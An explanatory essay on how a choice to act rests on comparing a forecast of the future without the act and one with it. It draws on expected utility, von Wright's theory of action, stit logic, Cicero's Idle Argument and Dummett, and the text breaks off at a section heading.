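# How expectations about the future with and without one's own action ground a choice to act

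## Two forecasts in one decision

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options when it cannot be sure what will follow. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a legislature. Philosophers of action ask what must be true of an agent for something it does to count as a choice. Expectations about the future matter to both fields, especially how the future an agent expects if it acts compares with the future it expects if it does not.

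A farmer has a barn near a river, and heavy rain is coming. She can stack sandbags against the doors this afternoon or leave the barn as it is. She estimates a 30 percent chance that the barn will flood without the sandbags and a 10 percent chance with them. A flood would cost her 10,000 dollars in ruined hay and machinery. The sandbags cost 500 dollars, which she will not get back whether or not the water comes.

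### Working out the value of the sandbags

Without bags, the farmer has a 30 percent chance of losing 10,000, so the expected value is 0.3 × −10,000 = −3,000. With bags, she pays 500 for certain and still has a 10 percent chance of losing 10,000, so the expected value is −500 + (0.1 × −10,000) = −1,500. Stacking the bags leaves her 1,500 better off on average. Her actual loss by morning will be either 0 or 10,000 without bags, and either 500 or 10,500 with them. The expected values are averages of these results, weighted by their probabilities.

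The bags lower the chance of a 10,000 loss by 20 percentage points, which is worth 2,000, and they cost 500, so the farmer's expected gain is 1,500. She would break even if the bags cost 2,000, if a flood cost only 2,500, or if the chance of a flood in the unprotected barn were 15 percent. If the barn stood on higher ground and the chance of a flood were 10 percent with or without bags, the expected value of a sandbagged barn would still be −1,500, but the bags would make her 500 worse off.

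Decision theorists have a standard vocabulary for such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces it with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella, and divides the problem into acts, states and outcomes. Outcomes are the results the agent cares about. States are the things outside the agent's control that help to determine the outcome. In the farmer's case the state is the height of the river and not the flooding of the barn, since the flooding depends partly on what she does. Her numbers fit a table with three river levels:

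| | River stays below the door sill (70%) | River tops the sill but not the bags (20%) | River tops the bags (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the barn | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Stack the bags | −500 | −500 | −10,500 |

The bags help only at the river level in the middle column, where they save her 9,500. At the other two levels, she spends 500 and gets no benefit.

An option is something the agent can do in the situation and believes it can do. A stack of bags that the farmer has forgotten about gives her no option, and neither does a broken pump that she believes works. Stopping the rain is not an option either. Aristotle drew this boundary in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he says that people deliberate about what is in their power and that nobody deliberates about droughts and rains. He counted as possible whatever our own efforts might bring about, and in a sense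 also what our friends' efforts might, since the starting point is still in us, so asking a neighbour to stack the bags would be an option.

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, for an option A:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, meaning a number for how good it is by the agent's lights, and P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome on the supposition that the agent takes option A. (Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to read "on the supposition", but their readings agree about the barn so long as stacking the bags is no sign of how high the river will rise.)

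Utility need not be proportional to money. The Stanford entry cites Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 argument that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 or nothing, while a pauper should not, because each further ducat means less to someone who already has many. To apply this to the barn, suppose that the farmer owns 12,000 dollars in all and that her utility grows with the logarithm of her wealth, a common way to model Bernoulli's point. Facing the night without bags is then as good to her as having about 7,010 dollars for certain, and facing it with bags is as good as having about 9,380. The bags are worth some 2,370 dollars to her, well above the 1,500 that the plain average gives, because a flood would take nearly everything she has.

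The size of the gaps between utilities can also reverse a decision, even when the outcomes stay in the same order. Suppose the chance of rain in the umbrella case is 60 percent, and getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. To keep the sums simple, the farmer example from here on counts each dollar as one unit of utility.

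The baseline forecast is what the agent expects to happen if it does nothing. For the farmer, this is a 30 percent chance of a flood, with an expected value of −3,000. The action forecast is what the agent expects to happen if it performs a given act. Here, it is a 10 percent chance of a flood and a cost of 500 for the bags, with an expected value of −1,500. The difference is the gap in outcome or value between the two forecasts, in this case a 20-percentage-point reduction in flood risk, or a gain of 1,500 in expected value.

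Each act has its own action forecast. If the farmer instead spent 300 on moving half the goods to a neighbour's loft, the chance of a flood would still be 30 percent, but a flood would cost her 5,000. The expected value would be −1,800 and the difference +1,200, so the loft is better than doing nothing but worse than the sandbags. The EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning* gives the general rule that in ranking actions we want to know how good each one is relative to the alternatives.

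### What will happen, and what would happen

A baseline forecast is easy to confuse with a plain prediction. Suppose the farmer's insurer has known her for twenty years and is 90 percent sure that she will stack the bags. The insurer should put the chance of a flood at 12 percent (0.9 × 10 percent plus 0.1 × 30 percent). That may be an excellent prediction, but it would mislead the farmer if she used it as her baseline. If she took 12 percent to be the risk of doing nothing, the bags would seem to reduce the risk by only two percentage points, a benefit worth 200, and they cost 500. She would therefore not stack them, and the chance of a flood would be 30 percent.

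A cruder version of the confusion treats the outcome as settled whatever one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. The farmer could likewise reason that if the barn floods tonight, the sandbags did no good, and if it stays dry, she did not need them. Both arguments leave out how the act changes the probabilities. The barn may stay dry because the bags hold the water back.

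The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies the United States Congress with budget estimates, regularly publishes baseline projections of federal spending and revenue for the next ten years. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), these projections assume that current laws on spending and revenue will generally remain in place, and the agency does not attempt to predict how Congress might amend them. In its latest outlook, CBO projects a deficit of $1.9 trillion for fiscal year 2026 and federal debt of 120 percent of gross domestic product in 2036. The projections give Congress a benchmark against which to measure a bill, which is useful even to someone who expects the tax code to change before 2036. CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* states that they are not meant as a prediction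 of budgetary outcomes.

CBO predicts what people outside Congress will do. Its estimate for a farm bill, for example, includes the changes in crop production that would follow if the bill passed. CBO assumes no change only in the conduct of Congress, the body making the decision. So if the 2030 deficit differs from the projection, the difference is a forecasting error if CBO misjudged economic growth under the laws it took as given, but not if Congress cut taxes in 2028.

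The farmer also wishes for a dry night. Aristotle observed that people can wish for the impossible, such as immortality, or for things their own efforts could never bring about, such as a certain athlete's victory, but that nobody chooses such things. We wish to be healthy, he wrote, and choose what will make us healthy. In the farmer's calculation, her wish for a dry barn belongs in the utilities, as the 10,000 she would hate to lose, and should not affect the probabilities. If she lowers the 30 percent to 15 because she cannot bear the thought of a flood, her wish has changed her baseline forecast, and at 15 percent the bags no longer seem worth stacking.

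### The future that does not come about

A counterfactual is a statement of what would happen, or would have happened, if something were otherwise, such as "If the farmer had left the barn open, it would have flooded." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts such statements with ordinary "if" statements about what is actually the case. Suppose sandbags are standing at the barn doors in the morning. "If the farmer didn't put them there, somebody else did" is true, because the bags are there. But the counterfactual "If the farmer hadn't put them there, somebody else would have" may well be false.

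The word "counterfactual" is a little misleading, since the "if" part can turn out to be true. A doctor may say that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he shows now, and mean it as evidence that Jones did take arsenic. Counterfactuals can also be about the future. *Counterfactuals for the future* notes that writers often describe them as retrospective, but uses them to look ahead when choosing a treatment. The farmer is also looking ahead when she thinks this afternoon, "if I were to leave the barn, it might well flood" and "if I were to stack the bags, it probably wouldn't". At that point, neither "if" is contrary to fact.

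She cannot both stack the bags at the barn doors and leave the barn as it is on the same night, so by nightfall at least one of her two forecasts is about a future that will not come about, however carefully she made them. If she stacks the bags, this is true of her baseline forecast. If she does nothing, it is true of her action forecast, and if she moves the goods to the loft instead, it is true of both.

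Statisticians meet the same obstacle when they try to measure the effect of a treatment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the effect of a treatment on a single unit as the response with the treatment minus the response without it. He called the fact that nobody can observe both responses on the same unit the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." For the farmer, the unit is this barn on this night. The textbook chapter *Causality*, using the example of a headache and an aspirin, defines the effect as a comparison of two possible outcomes at the same moment, so comparing the barn before and after the storm does not measure the effect of the sandbags. If a sandbagged barn is dry at noon and has a foot of water in it at midnight, the bags may still have helped, because the same barn without them might have had three feet at midnight.

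A good result can leave the farmer just as unsure. She stacks the bags and finds the barn dry in the morning. In her table, a sandbagged barn stays dry at two river levels, which together have a probability of 90 percent. The bags make the difference only at the middle level, which has a probability of 20 percent. Given only that the barn is dry, the chance that the bags saved it is 20 in 90, or about 22 percent.

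The economist James Buchanan argued in *Cost and Choice* (1969) that the cost of a choice is the value the chooser places on the best alternative she gives up. That value "is and must remain wholly speculative", because choosing destroys any chance of realising the alternative and so of measuring its value. Buchanan is right that the value cannot be measured, but speculation can be better or worse informed. If the farmer finds a tidemark on the bags well above the sill, she has excellent grounds for thinking that the barn would have flooded without them, even though she never saw it flood. Holland stresses the word "observe", and allows that a person may reasonably believe she knows both responses of a light switch, provided that certain assumptions hold which she cannot test directly.

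The farmer uses both forecasts. A much stronger thesis is that no agent can choose to act without both a baseline forecast and an action forecast. An agent with only one might still move, and the movement might even turn out well, but according to the thesis it would not be a choice. The forecasts need not be numerical or correct. A farmer who thinks only that the barn will probably flood if she leaves it, and that bags would probably keep the water out, has both forecasts, even if she is wrong on both counts.

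## Acting as changing what would otherwise happen

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright included a comparison between two futures in his account of what an act is. In *Norm and Action* (1963), he described acting as interfering with the course of nature. The book's chapter *Act and Ability* gives two conditions for opening a door. The door must be closed, and it must not be about to open "of itself". Von Wright wrote that if a spring pulls a door open whenever it closes, there is no such act as opening that door, though there may be an act of closing it or keeping it closed.

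The condition that the door must start out closed is very old. Segerberg's history of the logic of action, *Getting Started* (1992), finds something like it in Anselm of Canterbury (1033–1109), for whom bringing something about, in the proper sense, meant making it the case when it was not the case before. Anselm compared the world before the act with the world after it. Von Wright added a comparison between the world with the agent's interference and the world without it.

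### Four acts and four forbearances

A door is either open or closed now, and if nobody touches it, it will either stay as it is or change. This gives four situations, and von Wright found one elementary act and one matching forbearance in each. In his terms, an agent can produce, destroy, preserve or suppress the door's state of being open.

| Door now | Door if left alone | Act | Forbearance |
|---|---|---|---|
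| Closed | Stays closed | Producing: opening it | Leaving it closed |
| Open | Stays open | Destroying: closing it | Leaving it open |
| Open | Closes | Preserving: holding it open | Letting it close |
| Closed | Opens | Suppressing: holding it shut | Letting it open |

In every row, the act leaves the door in a different state from the one in the second column, and the forbearance leaves it in the state listed there. Someone who holds a door open against a spring is acting, because the door would otherwise close, even though nothing visibly changes.

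Forbearance is not doing something one is able to do on a given occasion. Nobody can forbear to change the weather or to close a window that is already closed. In this weakest sense, the agent need not know that she has the opportunity, so a farmer who has forgotten that there are sandbags in her shed forbears to stack them. Von Wright listed stronger senses in which the agent knows that she could do the thing, decides against it, or decides against it while feeling tempted to do it.

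The book's next chapter, *The Logic of Action*, argues that these eight acts and forbearances exclude one another. They cover every case only if the agent can perform all four acts. A child who has learned to open a window but not to close it neither closes an open window nor forbears to close it.

In 1968 von Wright expressed the comparison as a three-place formula, which Lucas (2006), in *Von Wright's Action Revisited*, writes as Ac(φ, χ, ψ). Here φ holds now, χ holds once the agent has acted, and ψ would have held if the agent had not acted. Opening a door is Ac(closed, open, closed), holding it open is Ac(open, open, closed), and letting it close is Ac(open, closed, closed). The eight ways to fill the three places with "open" and "closed" match the eight entries in the table. Von Wright never named the state in the last place, so Segerberg called it the "null-point". It serves as a baseline,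 but it is a fact about what would have happened, whether or not anybody forecast it.

Von Wright kept this counterfactual in his later work. In *Making Something Happen*, Keil quotes his 1976 statement that an agent who acts productively brings about a change "on an occasion when no change would otherwise have occurred". Keil points out that we imply this whenever we say that somebody opened a window.

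### The state of the door and the beliefs of the agent

The economist Ludwig von Mises gave three conditions for a person to act in a passage of *Human Action* (1949), which Mises Daily reprints as *Acting Man*. The person must feel some uneasiness, imagine a more satisfactory state of affairs, and expect that purposeful behaviour can remove or at least relieve the uneasiness. The farmer in the earlier example dreads a flood, pictures a dry barn, and expects sandbags to help. A man who merely wishes for sunshine meets the first two conditions but not the third, so he does not act.

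Mises's conditions all concern the agent's mind, while von Wright's conditions for opening a door concern the door, and an agent can meet either set without the other. If the farmer starts a broken pump, believing that it works, she meets Mises's conditions but pumps out no water. If she forgets her sandbags, she forbears, in von Wright's weakest sense, to stack them, even though she never thought about them.

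Von Wright did recognise a condition on what a person must believe, but he applied it to trying. A swimmer can try to cross a river when he is unsure whether he can reach the far bank. Von Wright argued that nobody can even try to jump to the moon, because we are convinced that it is impossible. In his view, "I try although I know that I shall fail" is a contradiction.

Deciding depends on what the agent believes, because the facts that von Wright's conditions refer to are often still unknown when she has to decide. Keeping the barn dry is a case of suppressing, so the farmer can do it only if the barn would otherwise flood. Stacking the bags counts as keeping the barn dry only at the middle river level in her table, though she does the same lifting and carrying at all three levels. She has to choose this afternoon, before she knows how high the river will rise, so she can only go by what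 she expects.

The farmer can act without being certain that the bags will work. *Uneasiness and Scarcity* (Oliva Córdoba 2017), a defence of Mises, analyses acting as doing something because one wants something and believes, roughly, that the deed is sufficient for getting it. That is too strict for the farmer, who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the barn will flood even with the bags. Mises's own wording fits her better because it requires only an expectation that the behaviour can relieve the uneasiness.

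Mises's conditions also omit the agent's expectation about what will happen if he doesn't act. Suppose a man has hiccups, wants them gone, and knows that holding his breath would stop them, but expects them to stop in a few seconds whatever he does. He meets all three conditions and still has no reason to hold his breath, because he doesn't believe von Wright's "would not otherwise" is true of his hiccups. Von Wright himself treated this condition as something the agent believes when he wrote about experiments. Popa, in *Causality, Human Action, and Experimentation*, quotes a passage from 1971 in which an experimenter changes one state of a system on the assumption, which is a baseline forecast, that it will not change "unless we change it".

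### Two gunmen and a man in reserve

The natural way to check von Wright's counterfactual is to ask whether the outcome would have been different without one agent's action. Von Wright raised a case in which this check fails. Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Since the victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, the check implies that neither killed him, although he clearly did not die of natural causes.

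Von Wright's answer was that each gunman killed the victim. They did not do it jointly, as two people might carry a table too heavy for one, because each shot was enough. He could say this because he took a change to happen "of itself" only when it happens independently of any agent's interference. To find the baseline for the first gunman, we therefore remove the second gunman as well, and without either of them the victim lives. Von Wright contrasted this with a man who dies of a stroke at the very moment when somebody shoots at him. The stroke stays in the baseline because it is no agent's doing. Nobody killed the man, although the shooter may have attempted murder.

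Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) contains a harder case. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not get involved. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against it will he step in and make sure that Jones does it anyway. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt used the case to argue that people can be morally responsible for what they did even if they could not have done otherwise.

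Suppose Black wants a door opened. The door would have opened even if Jones had not decided to open it, so his decision makes no difference to whether it ends up open. On von Wright's account Jones still opens it, because the door would have stayed closed if neither man had acted. Jones cannot leave the door closed on this occasion, but he still has the general ability to leave doors closed. Von Wright distinguished this kind of ability from success on a single occasion, and held that someone who prevents an act takes away only the success.

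This answer depends entirely on the distinction between agents and nature, which is hard to defend. A spring counts as nature even if a carpenter fitted it yesterday. If Black replaced himself with a spring that would pull the door open a second later, Jones's push would be the same as before, but von Wright would have to deny that Jones opened the door, because it would now be about to open of itself. Likewise, if the second gunman were replaced with a falling boulder that would have killed the victim at the same instant, the first gunman would no longer count as a killer, although his bullet did the same thing as before.

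Segerberg ran into a related problem when he tried to turn von Wright's idea into a formal model. He described each occasion by a list of what every agent does, with 0 for doing nothing, so that von Wright's baseline is the outcome when every entry is 0. He then considered a natural definition, on which an agent produces an outcome if it comes about and the agent had an opportunity to produce it. On one version of "opportunity", the outcome must be absent at the start, it must be the case that it would stay absent if everybody did nothing, and the agent must have an option that secures it whatever the others do. Both gunmen satisfy this definition, but so does a gunman who leaves his pistol in its holster while the other one fires, since he too had the opportunity and the victim is dead. Segerberg concluded that the outcome has to come about *because of* what the agent does, and that his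 model could not express this.

### A baseline with nobody in it

Removing every agent from the baseline helps to settle who killed the victim, but it does not help somebody decide what to do. Suppose the farmer has a neighbour who is 80 percent likely to protect her barn with his own sandbags if he sees that she has not done so. If nobody acts, the chance of a flood is 30 percent, and stacking her own bags is better than that. But if she alone does nothing, the chance of a flood is 14 percent (0.8 × 10 percent plus 0.2 × 30 percent), so leaving the barn to the neighbour has an expected value of −1,400. Stacking the bags herself has an expected value of −1,500, because she has to pay for them. She does better to leave the barn alone, but she would see this only if her baseline forecast included the neighbour.

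The second gunman is in a similar position if he knows that the first is about to fire. If he shoots, he will have killed a man who would have lived had there been no gunmen. But the man will die even if the second gunman holds his fire, so his shot does not change whether the man dies. To know what difference his shot would make, he needs to compare shooting with holding his fire, although he may care about more than that difference.

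Von Wright's view of forbearance moved in this direction. In 1963 he held that if someone else opens a window I have been leaving closed, I lose the opportunity to forbear opening it, so I can forbear only while the window stays closed. In a later text that Segerberg quotes, he says that I can omit to produce a state and another agent can take the opportunity to produce it. This later view covers the farmer who leaves her barn unprotected and finds sandbags there an hour later.

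### Seeing to it that something happens

Nuel Belnap and his collaborators created the logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, which represents action without removing agents. *The Logic of Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes stit as one of two main groups of theories in the field. Stit theorists picture time as a tree that branches towards the future. Several complete courses of events, called histories, run through each moment. An agent's choice narrows these to a smaller set, but chance and other agents still determine which history in the set comes about.

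In the 1990s John Horty and Belnap defined a "deliberative" form of stit. An agent sees to it that A if A holds on every history that her choice leaves open and fails on at least one history that was possible at the moment of choice. The second condition means that A was not already settled. An older form, which *STIT logic* calls the "Chellas" stit, requires only that the agent's choice guarantee A. Under that form, an agent sees to it that two and two make four whatever she chooses.

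The deliberative form handles the case of the gunmen, provided that each shot is certain to kill and each man chooses freely. Each man's decision to fire guarantees the death, and there was a possible history in which neither fired, so each saw to it that the victim died. This conclusion doesn't depend on what would have happened if one of them had not fired.

Jones's case depends on whether Black could still change his mind. If he could, there is a history in which Jones leaves the door alone and Black lets him, so Jones sees to it that the door opens. If Black is certain to intervene, the door opens on every history. The outcome is then settled before Jones chooses, so he does not see to it, even though he opens the door himself. The condition that the outcome not be settled is usually weaker than von Wright's, but it is stricter here.

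The farmer does not see to it that her barn stays dry either. The river might top the bags, so her choice does not guarantee that the barn stays dry, even if the bags turn out to save it. She sees to it only that the bags are at the doors. To decide whether to put them there, she needs to know how likely they are to work, and the definition contains no probabilities.

### Instruments and expectations

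Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *Action theories* (2018), class stit among the theories that identify an action with its result, while other theories also keep track of the means. Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022), built a logic of the second kind, which starts from von Wright and adds what the agent expects. They object that von Wright's reading of action is too strong, because his agent ensures the result by acting and its absence by not acting. The farmer can ensure neither, since a barn with bags may flood and a barn without them may stay dry.

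Under their central definition, a type of action is an instrument for a purpose, for a given agent at a given moment, if it has led to that purpose at least once in the agent's past and the agent expects it to do so again in the immediate future. It is an excellent instrument if it has always worked so far. Dart-throwing would then be an excellent instrument for hitting the bullseye for a beginner whose only throw was a lucky hit, so they suggest that one may also require a minimum number of attempts. The agent's expectation can be wrong. In one of their models, an action that has always worked fails when the agent expects it to work again.

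This definition makes Mises's third condition precise and bases the expectation on the agent's own experience. A farmer who has never used sandbags has no such experience, and van Berkel and colleagues leave expectations based on advice or theoretical knowledge to future work. The definition also lacks a baseline for what would happen without the action. Suppose a farmer sings to the river before every storm, and her unprotected barn has stayed dry in seven storms out of ten. If "has led to" means only that a dry barn followed, and she expects another dry night, her singing is an instrument for keeping the barn dry under this definition.

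The logic does offer a way to catch the mistake. Van Berkel and colleagues rank instruments by their past success, and they count negative actions, such as not crossing the street, as actions. The farmer could therefore compare storms when she sang with storms when she kept quiet. If the barn stayed dry seven times in ten either way, she can learn from the storms when she did nothing that singing is no better than silence.

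## Why choosing seems to need both forecasts

The thesis that no agent can choose to act without both a baseline forecast and an action forecast rests on an argument with four premises:

- To choose is to take one option over another for a reason.
- The reason is a difference the agent believes its choice would make to what happens.
- A difference has two terms, just as a difference in height needs two heights.
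- One of the two terms is what would happen if the agent did not act.

An agent choosing to act compares what would happen if it acted with what would happen if it didn't, so it needs a forecast of each. Economists and philosophers also describe preferences as comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a preference rates one item relative to another, while a word such as "good" rates an item by itself.

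Suppose the farmer has only a baseline forecast. She expects a 30 percent chance of a flood if she leaves the barn alone, and she has no idea what sandbags would do. She has good reason to worry, but no more reason to stack sandbags than to try anything else.

Suppose instead that she has only an action forecast, a 10 percent chance of a flood with the bags in place. The forecast is the same for the barn where stacking the bags gains her 1,500 and the barn on higher ground where stacking them loses her 500, so she cannot tell from it which barn she owns.

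### The patient who stays in bed

An ancient argument shows what goes wrong when someone uses one forecast for both futures. Cicero set it out in *On Fate* (44 BC), available in Latin and English on the website Logic Museum. He explained that philosophers called it the Idle Argument because anyone who followed it would do nothing in life. A sick man reasons that if he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor. If he is fated not to recover, he won't, whether or not he calls one. One or the other is fated, so he concludes that there is no point in calling.

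Cicero noticed that the argument can be made without the word "fate". The patient can say instead that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. This version relies only on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* calls the principle of bivalence, which holds that every statement, including those about the future, is either true or false. It can therefore also mislead people who do not believe in fate.

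The patient considers two possible outcomes, but in each case he assumes that what will happen if he stays in bed will also happen if he calls a doctor. He has a baseline but has never made an action forecast. Imagine 100 people with his illness, of whom 60 would recover without a doctor and 90 with one, and suppose that the doctor harms nobody. Sixty of them do not need the doctor and the doctor cannot save another ten, so the patient's assumption is true of these 70 people whether or not they call, but the other 30 will recover only if they call. The patient does not know which group he is in, so calling raises his chance of recovery from 60 to 90 percent.

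Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed everything happens by fate, so he needed an answer. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones, in which one event is fated together with another. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because his doing so is fated too. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it does not follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, Chrysippus said, calling the doctor is as fated as recovering.

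Cicero's example of a simple fact is that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this example inapt because when Socrates dies depends on what he does. He suggests that Cicero may have mixed up his examples.

Chrysippus was right that an outcome can be certain and still depend on an act, but his reply does not give the patient a reason to call the doctor. If everything is fated, a visit from the patient's cousin on the same afternoon is fated along with the recovery, even though it may do him no good. Wrestling requires an opponent by definition, but saying whether the patient would recover without a doctor takes medical knowledge.

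Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, rejected Chrysippus's reply. He argued that if everything has prior causes, everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. O'Keefe warns that Carneades devised positions for the sake of argument and probably did not endorse them. Carneades's argument is about determinism, but the mistake in "whether or not" is a mistake even if determinism is false.

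### Precautions in an air raid

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, recalled a version of the argument that was very popular in London during the bombing. The siren sounds, and a man sets off for the shelter. A fatalist tells him that either a bomb will kill him or it will not. If it will, his precautions will not work, and if it will not, they are unnecessary. People even said of particular bombs that each one either had your number on it or did not.

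The natural reply is that the man may survive because he went to the shelter. Dummett agreed, but he wanted an answer that did not depend on the exact meaning of "if", which he considered notoriously hard to explain. He therefore let the fatalist use a weak "if", on which "If you take no precautions, you will not be killed" follows from "You will not be killed". On that reading, if the man does take precautions, "If you take no precautions, you will be killed" is also true, because the "if" part of both sentences is false. So the fatalist cannot infer from the first sentence that the precautions are useless.

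For Dummett, precautions can be effective if two statements are true: the man will not be killed if he takes them, and he will be killed if he does not. The first is an action forecast and the second is a baseline forecast.

With the weak "if", however, this test is much too easy to pass. Suppose the man puts on a lucky hat, stays in bed and survives. "If he wears the hat, he will not be killed" is true. "If he does not wear the hat, he will be killed" is also true in the weak sense, because he does wear it, so the hat counts as an effective precaution. The weak "if" is enough to refute the fatalist, but the man needs to know what would happen if he stayed at home in order to decide whether to go to the shelter.

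Dummett then imagined a chief who dances to make his young men brave on a lion hunt. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and travel home for two days. The chief dances for all six days, although the hunt is over after four. We tell him that once the hunt is over, the men have already been either brave or cowardly, so dancing after that is either superfluous or fruitless. The chief answers that he has good evidence for both statements he needs. An earlier chief danced for only four days, several years running, and the results were disastrous.

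Dummett argued that this answer is as good as his own answer to the fatalist, because the two are exactly parallel. Many readers will still feel that the last two days of dancing cannot help. The chief has evidence that bravery goes with dancing, but not that it depends on dancing. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether he needs evidence of that dependence.

### Sweets, rules and promises

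People often take one thing over another without a reason for taking that one. Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose among alternatives only when what they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". In *Opting* (1985), Ullmann-Margalit described a bowl of what look like identical sweets, where you may take only one and would rather have one than none. She quoted Leibniz's view that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice".

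Picking is common. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains in a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, that the items need not be identical. A shopper can pick between two cans of soup without knowing, or without caring, how they differ. According to *The Concept of Picking*, the agent in such cases has to fall back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses hard cases, in which there are reasons for each option but weighing them against each other does not settle the choice.

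The person with the bowl has a reason to take a sweet, since she prefers having one to having none. She lacks only a reason to take this sweet rather than the one beside it. Picking between two acts therefore doesn't change how either compares with doing nothing.

A tie between acting and not acting is harder for the argument. If the bags cost 2,000, the farmer's two forecasts have the same expected value, and she might stack the bags on a whim. By Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's definition, she has then picked rather than chosen, so the premise that people choose for a reason still holds. Somebody who counts whims as choices can reject that premise. But the thesis is about what grounds a choice, and since a whim has no grounds, this objection weakens the thesis only slightly.

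Rules and habits are a more serious problem, because people who follow them often do not think about what difference the act will make. Pettigrew describes "second-order decisions", which are decisions about how to decide, such as deciding to always take the left-hand can. Suppose the farmer stacks her bags whenever the radio gives a flood warning, without estimating that night's risk. If she adopted this rule because she expected fewer floods with it than without it, she made one comparison that covers many nights.

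Somebody else may have made the comparison for her. Pettigrew presents the presumption of innocence as society's decision to acquit when the evidence is evenly balanced, because we would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. A juror can follow the rule without making that comparison again. For some habits, perhaps nobody ever made the comparison. If the farmer stacks bags only because her father did, a defender of the thesis has to say that she is not choosing to stack them, at least until it occurs to her that she could stop.

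Duties raise a different difficulty. Suppose the farmer has promised to put ten bags at her neighbour's door. She is sure that his barn will stay dry with or without them, and she puts them there because she promised. A decision theorist can treat the kept promise as part of the outcome, so her reason is still a difference between two futures, one in which she has kept her word and one in which she has broken it. But she can know this difference without knowing anything about the river, so for promises the thesis requires little more than that she understands what she is doing.

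### Knowing the difference without knowing the terms

Calculating a difference takes two forecasts, but an agent can sometimes compare two options without either. One way is to check whether one option dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Suppose the county offers to stack the farmer's bags for free. Accepting would leave her no worse off in any column of her table of river levels, and 10,000 better off if the river topped the sill but not the bags. She should accept even if she has no idea how likely a flood is.

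Dominance reasoning doesn't require the probabilities of the states, but it does require beliefs about what the act would change. She still has to compare the two rows in each column, and she has to believe that the bags do not affect how high the river rises. The student's argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that studying is wasted effort fails this requirement. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a similar case, in which a student draws up a table with one column for "will pass" and another for "won't pass". She has more fun in each column if she does not study, so not studying seems to dominate, but which column she ends up in depends on whether she studies. The patient with the Idle Argument makes the same mistake.

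An agent can also learn directly how much difference an action will make. A shopper with a two-dollar coupon knows that she will pay two dollars less, even if she has not added up her bill. An engineer could tell the farmer that stacking the bags will leave her 1,500 better off on average, after their cost, without telling her the chance of a flood. She would then have an excellent reason to stack them, even though she would have no forecast of what will happen if she does not.

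The difference is enough because any term common to all the options cancels when the agent compares their expected utilities. Suppose the utility of a result is the sum of two parts. One part, X, is the value of everything that her choice does not affect. The other part is the value of everything else, written Y_A if she takes option A and Y_B if she takes option B. Writing E for an expected value, and using the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

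EU(A) = E(X) + E(Y_A)

EU(B) = E(X) + E(Y_B)

EU(A) − EU(B) = E(Y_A) − E(Y_B)

E(X) is the same number in the first two lines, so it cancels when we subtract one line from the other. A is therefore better than B exactly when E(Y_A) is greater than E(Y_B), whatever the value of E(X).

For example, suppose the farmer also expects to lose 5,000 dollars' worth of wheat in a field she cannot protect tonight. Her expected value falls from −3,000 to −8,000 if she does nothing, from −1,500 to −6,500 if she stacks the bags, and from −1,800 to −6,800 if she moves goods to the loft. Stacking the bags is still the best option, by the same margins as before.

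The expected utility of doing nothing can itself be the common term. Let D(A) be EU(A) minus that expected utility. Each option's expected utility is then the expected utility of doing nothing plus the option's D, so two options can be compared by their Ds. For the farmer, D is 1,500 for the bags, 1,200 for the loft and 0 for doing nothing. She can tell from these three numbers that the bags are best, without knowing that doing nothing has an expected utility of −3,000.

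The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. *Choice in Economics* explains that expected utility theory fixes a person's utilities only up to a positive affine transformation, so we can add any constant to all of them, or multiply them all by any positive number, and they will still represent the same preferences. An added constant cancels when we subtract one utility from another, so the differences can be compared with one another, but the level means nothing by itself. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, apply the same cancellation to predictions of whole futures and use it to build a learning system.

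### When the baseline level still decides

The cancellation helps only an agent who knows the difference in utility and wants the option with the highest expected utility. In three common situations, the agent also has to know the baseline level.

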